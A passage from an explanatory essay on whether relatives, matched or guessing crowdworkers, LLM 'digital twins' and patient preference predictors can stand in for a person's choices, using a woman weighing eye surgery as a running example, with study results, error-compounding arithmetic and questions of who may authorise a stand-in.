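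These studies are about comas, strokes and resuscitation, which most of the people answering had presumably never experienced. Carla's sister might do much better at predicting whether Carla would spend two months away from her children. She would probably struggle more to predict how much glare Carla would accept in exchange for convenience, since Carla finds that hard to say herself.

### Strangers who have seen examples

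*A Crowd of Your Own* (Organisciak, Teevan and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways of using paid strangers as stand-ins for a person. In taste-matching, workers rate the same sample items as the person, and the researchers pick a worker whose ratings are similar. That worker then rates new items according to their own taste. In taste-grokking, workers see the person's ratings of sample items and guess how the person would rate the rest.

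The researchers collected 100 pictures of salt and pepper shakers and 100 pictures of restaurant meals in Boston and Seattle. Thirty workers on Mechanical Turk rated each set from one to five stars. For matching, each worker in turn played the principal, with 20 ratings as a sample. For guessing, the researchers used only four principals per set and showed workers ten of the principal's ratings. They measured the typical error in stars, as the square root of the average squared error:

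| Method | Salt shakers | Boston meals | Seattle meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random worker's own ratings | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Average of three random workers' own ratings | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Best match among ten workers | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| One worker's guess | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Average of five workers' guesses | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.28 |

Guessing worked better for salt shakers, and matching worked better for food. Workers mostly explained their opinions of salt shakers by visual style, which a stranger can pick up from a few examples. Taste in food seemed to depend on factors the pictures didn't show, which a matched worker can share without either person being able to name them.

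The second row of the table matters most for Carla. For the Boston meals, averaging five guesses gave an error of 1.38, the same as averaging three random workers' own ratings, so the principal's examples added nothing beyond what people in general find appetising. For salt shakers, the guesses had an error of 1.07, compared with 1.51 for the random workers' ratings, so the guessers had learned something about the individual.

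Organisciak and colleagues also asked workers to highlight the parts of film reviews that a particular reader would want to know, and scored the overlap with that reader's own highlights from 0 to 1. A random worker scored 0.32, the best-matched workers 0.39, and the average guesser 0.30. The best of five guessers scored 0.52, but the researchers could not reliably identify that guesser in advance because the workers' rankings changed from one text to another. A follow-up, Organisciak's *Matching and Grokking* (2015), likewise concluded that guessing suits simpler tasks and that matching suits large crowds and tasks with hidden factors.

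Matching works by finding the few workers who resemble the principal, so its overseers aren't interchangeable. Guessing makes them partly interchangeable, because they are all trying to predict the same person's taste and their random errors can cancel out. That is why averaging the guesses helped so much with salt shakers. Averaging can't help when the examples don't show what drives the principal's taste.

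Carla could try either method by making 20 choices between imaginary treatments. A worker who made the same choices might share her dread of operations but have healthy eyes and an office job. Overseers would still have to supply the facts about Carla and ask the worker only to weigh them.

### Models of one person

In the best-known attempt to simulate individuals with a language model, Park and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and had them answer questions from a long-running American social survey. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulations matched participants' answers about 85% as accurately as participants matched their own when asked again. But the interview data were not public, so it was hard to check how closely the interviews had covered the survey's topics.

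Toubia and colleagues later built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), by asking more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences. They repeated some questions to measure consistency. A "digital twin" is a language model that receives one person's answers and predicts that person's answers to new questions. The 0.72 and 0.88 mentioned earlier are these twins' scores.

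Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. They gave the model (GPT-4.1) each person's full record, only 14 demographic facts, or nothing. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

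| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over using no personal information, and did not raise it significantly over using demographic facts. They improved the correlation more, which measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. But the correlation was still only 0.20, so the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

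Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, which tests whether the twins' answers capture differences between people.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used existing twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural experiments. One tested framing, in which describing the same outcomes in different words changes people's choices. Changing the words shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the group's behaviour fairly well. But among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, and the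 median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The group result doesn't depend on this match, and would be exactly the same if each twin were paired with a stranger.

This distinction determines what a twin is useful for. A company that wants to know how many taxi drivers would consider eye surgery needs only the group result, whereas Carla needs the correlation.

Peng and colleagues also found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were closer to the model's impersonal answers than to those of the people they represented. This would be a particular problem for Carla, whose preferences differ from most people's. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or stronger political views.

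Better models may not solve this by themselves. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found with any set-up was 0.23. Those models are no longer new, but Wang and colleagues tested six models in another setting, including GPT-5.4, and found that newer ones did better on some measures without reliably reducing the need for human answers. One possible reason, described in *Synthetic Personalities*, is that the later training that turns a model into an assistant makes it behave less like a person.

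Twins do better on some narrow tasks. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) used them to predict how smokers would rate messages meant to help them quit. The best twins predicted the exact rating (out of five) 45% to 49% of the time, well ahead of the other methods in the study, and they ranked messages in the right order 66% to 75% of the time. A twin with that accuracy could be useful for choosing which message to send next, since a poor choice would do little harm.

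Choices between medical treatments are closer to Carla's problem. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of choices. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off. According to an earlier poster that appears to describe the same project, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, the researchers derived synthetic data for 50 patients from real patients' choices about cancer care. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. Synthetic patients may be more consistent than real ones, which would make them easier to predict.

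A language model may also be the wrong tool for predicting a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied how people choose which patient should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices got 82% right, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. The patients differed in a few listed features, much as Carla's options differ in convenience, money and risk. For such questions, a simple model fitted to 20 of her own choices might represent her better than a language model given her life story.

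Medical ethicists want to use such systems for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model trained on things a patient wrote or said. They have not yet finished and tested a full prototype. They concede that nobody can confirm its predictions with a patient who has lost the ability to decide, and that patients who recover may have changed their minds. They propose testing it on healthy people's answers to imaginary scenarios, as in the studies of relatives.

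*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that these predictors are always one or the other. Carla's case suggests why this might seem right. If she has written down how she feels about glare, overseers can read it themselves, and if she has written nothing relevant, a model has little evidence to use. But between these cases, she may have left plenty of indirect evidence, such as the insurance she buys and the routes she avoids after dark, and a model might combine it better than a reader could. Experiments would have to test this, and the results for digital twins so far are not encouraging.

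### How errors add up

A stand-in in a tree has to answer many questions. If each answer is right with probability 0.9, and the answers are independent, the chance that ten answers are all right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

At the relatives' rate of 68%, the chance that all ten are right is about 2%. For that chance to reach 90%, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Errors in the stand-in's answers are often not independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stand-in has misjudged how much Carla dreads operations, and that all ten answers depend on this. Then all ten are right 90% of the time and all ten are wrong the other 10%. This is better than the 35% chance of getting all ten right when errors are independent, but the mistakes are much harder to catch because the wrong answers are consistent with one another, so an overseer who checks for consistency will find no problem.

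Errors can also be spread out so that exactly one of the ten answers is wrong every time. If each answer is equally likely to be the wrong one, each is right 90% of the time, but all ten are never right together. So if we know only that a stand-in gets each answer right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

The studies above suggest that a stand-in often makes the same error across many answers. A relative's own attitude to risk affects every answer about risk, and a twin's bias towards the model's usual answers affects all its predictions. Taking a vote among repeated answers from the same twin would not remove that bias. Carla's sister and a model fitted to Carla's choices would probably make different mistakes, so overseers could ask both and go to Carla when they disagree.

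Some errors also leave the verdict unchanged. A stand-in can be somewhat wrong about how much weight Carla gives to risk and still recommend glasses. The 35% figure applies when every answer has to be right, as when each step depends on the one before.

Carla could check a stand-in by answering a random sample of its questions herself. She would need to answer about 140 to estimate an accuracy of around 90% to within five percentage points. Most would probably be routine, so she could see a good overall score even if the stand-in did poorly on the few that decide the outcome. It would make sense to sample more heavily from questions about trade-offs.

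### Which self to copy

All these tests score a stand-in on how well it matches what a person says now. But Carla may not want advice based on her present self. Suppose she told her stand-in in January that she wanted to stop letting fear of doctors run her life. In March, a copy of her present self says the risk of surgery isn't worth it, while a copy of the person she hopes to become says it is.

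Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that keep a model of each self and give the advice most likely to bring the user closer to the person they want to be. In his example, a host offers meat to a user who has lapsed from vegetarianism and hopes to return to it. The adviser points to that ambition, and the user replies that it doesn't describe them. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, or the user may have really changed, or may still hold the value and be making excuses.

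Lang calls the difficulty of choosing a reference point the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" sticks to the user's original values and may ignore a real change in them, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts every revision and may help the user rationalise a moment of weakness.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser asks what changed, compares the answer with what the user said and did before, and demands more explanation for a change that is sudden, large and poorly motivated. It can't overrule the user. If the user says they never held a value, the adviser's model of them is probably inaccurate. If they say they no longer hold it, they have probably changed. Lang acknowledges that someone insincere or mistaken could say either. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the adviser should not change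 its models until it learns more.

This is a philosophical proposal, and Lang reports no test of it. Its weak point is that most of the evidence comes from the person whose account is in doubt. That person also has to take part, which takes up the time a stand-in was supposed to save. Carla could have time for such a conversation about her fear of doctors, but not about every subquestion that involves risk.

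The aspiring self is also much harder to copy. Carla can answer test questions as she is now, but nobody has any answers from the person she hopes to become. Lang notes that people's picture of that person may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory. A stand-in would fill the gaps with guesses that no experiment could check. It seems safer to have the stand-in predict the present Carla and tell the overseers that she hopes to be braver. They can then ask her whether that ambition should count in this decision, since being braver would not change her dry eyes.

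Even the present self does not always judge the same way. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, imagines a finance chief who goes through 17 recommendations from AI agents after midnight and approves nearly all of them because she wants to go to bed. Earlier, when she was thinking more carefully, she might have set a rule that some of those approvals break. Schrage wants the agent to record the conflict and bring it back to her instead of silently obeying either the rule or the late-night instruction.

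### Who may authorise a stand-in

An accurate prediction does not by itself give anyone the right to act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the standard that surrogates are supposed to follow into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the answer should settle the matter. Better data can help answer the factual question but can't establish the moral claim.

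People who have acted as surrogates don't all accept the moral claim. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 of them. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that families and doctors might be obliged to follow a very accurate predictor even when they thought doing so would harm the patient.

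Carla can still decide for herself, so she can give a stand-in authority, limit it, and withdraw it when the stand-in gets her wrong. She might use a stand-in to rule out clinics that are too far away, but not to decide how much glare she would accept. A clinic that earns money from operations should not be able to appoint a stand-in for her, however well it predicts her choices. Some of the surrogates similarly feared that someone would use predictors to deny patients expensive care.

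Schrage argues that such a grant of authority deserves respect because the person made it explicitly, after reflection, away from temptation, and with a willingness to judge it by later results. Ticking a box on a clinic's website would not meet that standard.

Carla could also treat the stand-in's answers as drafts. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor fill in a person's instructions for future medical care while that person can still correct them. Carla could likewise correct drafts of the few answers that matter most to her decision, since reading a draft is quicker than writing one. But the drafts might influence her, and if she approves 40 of them at the end of a night shift, her approval will be weak evidence of what she wants.
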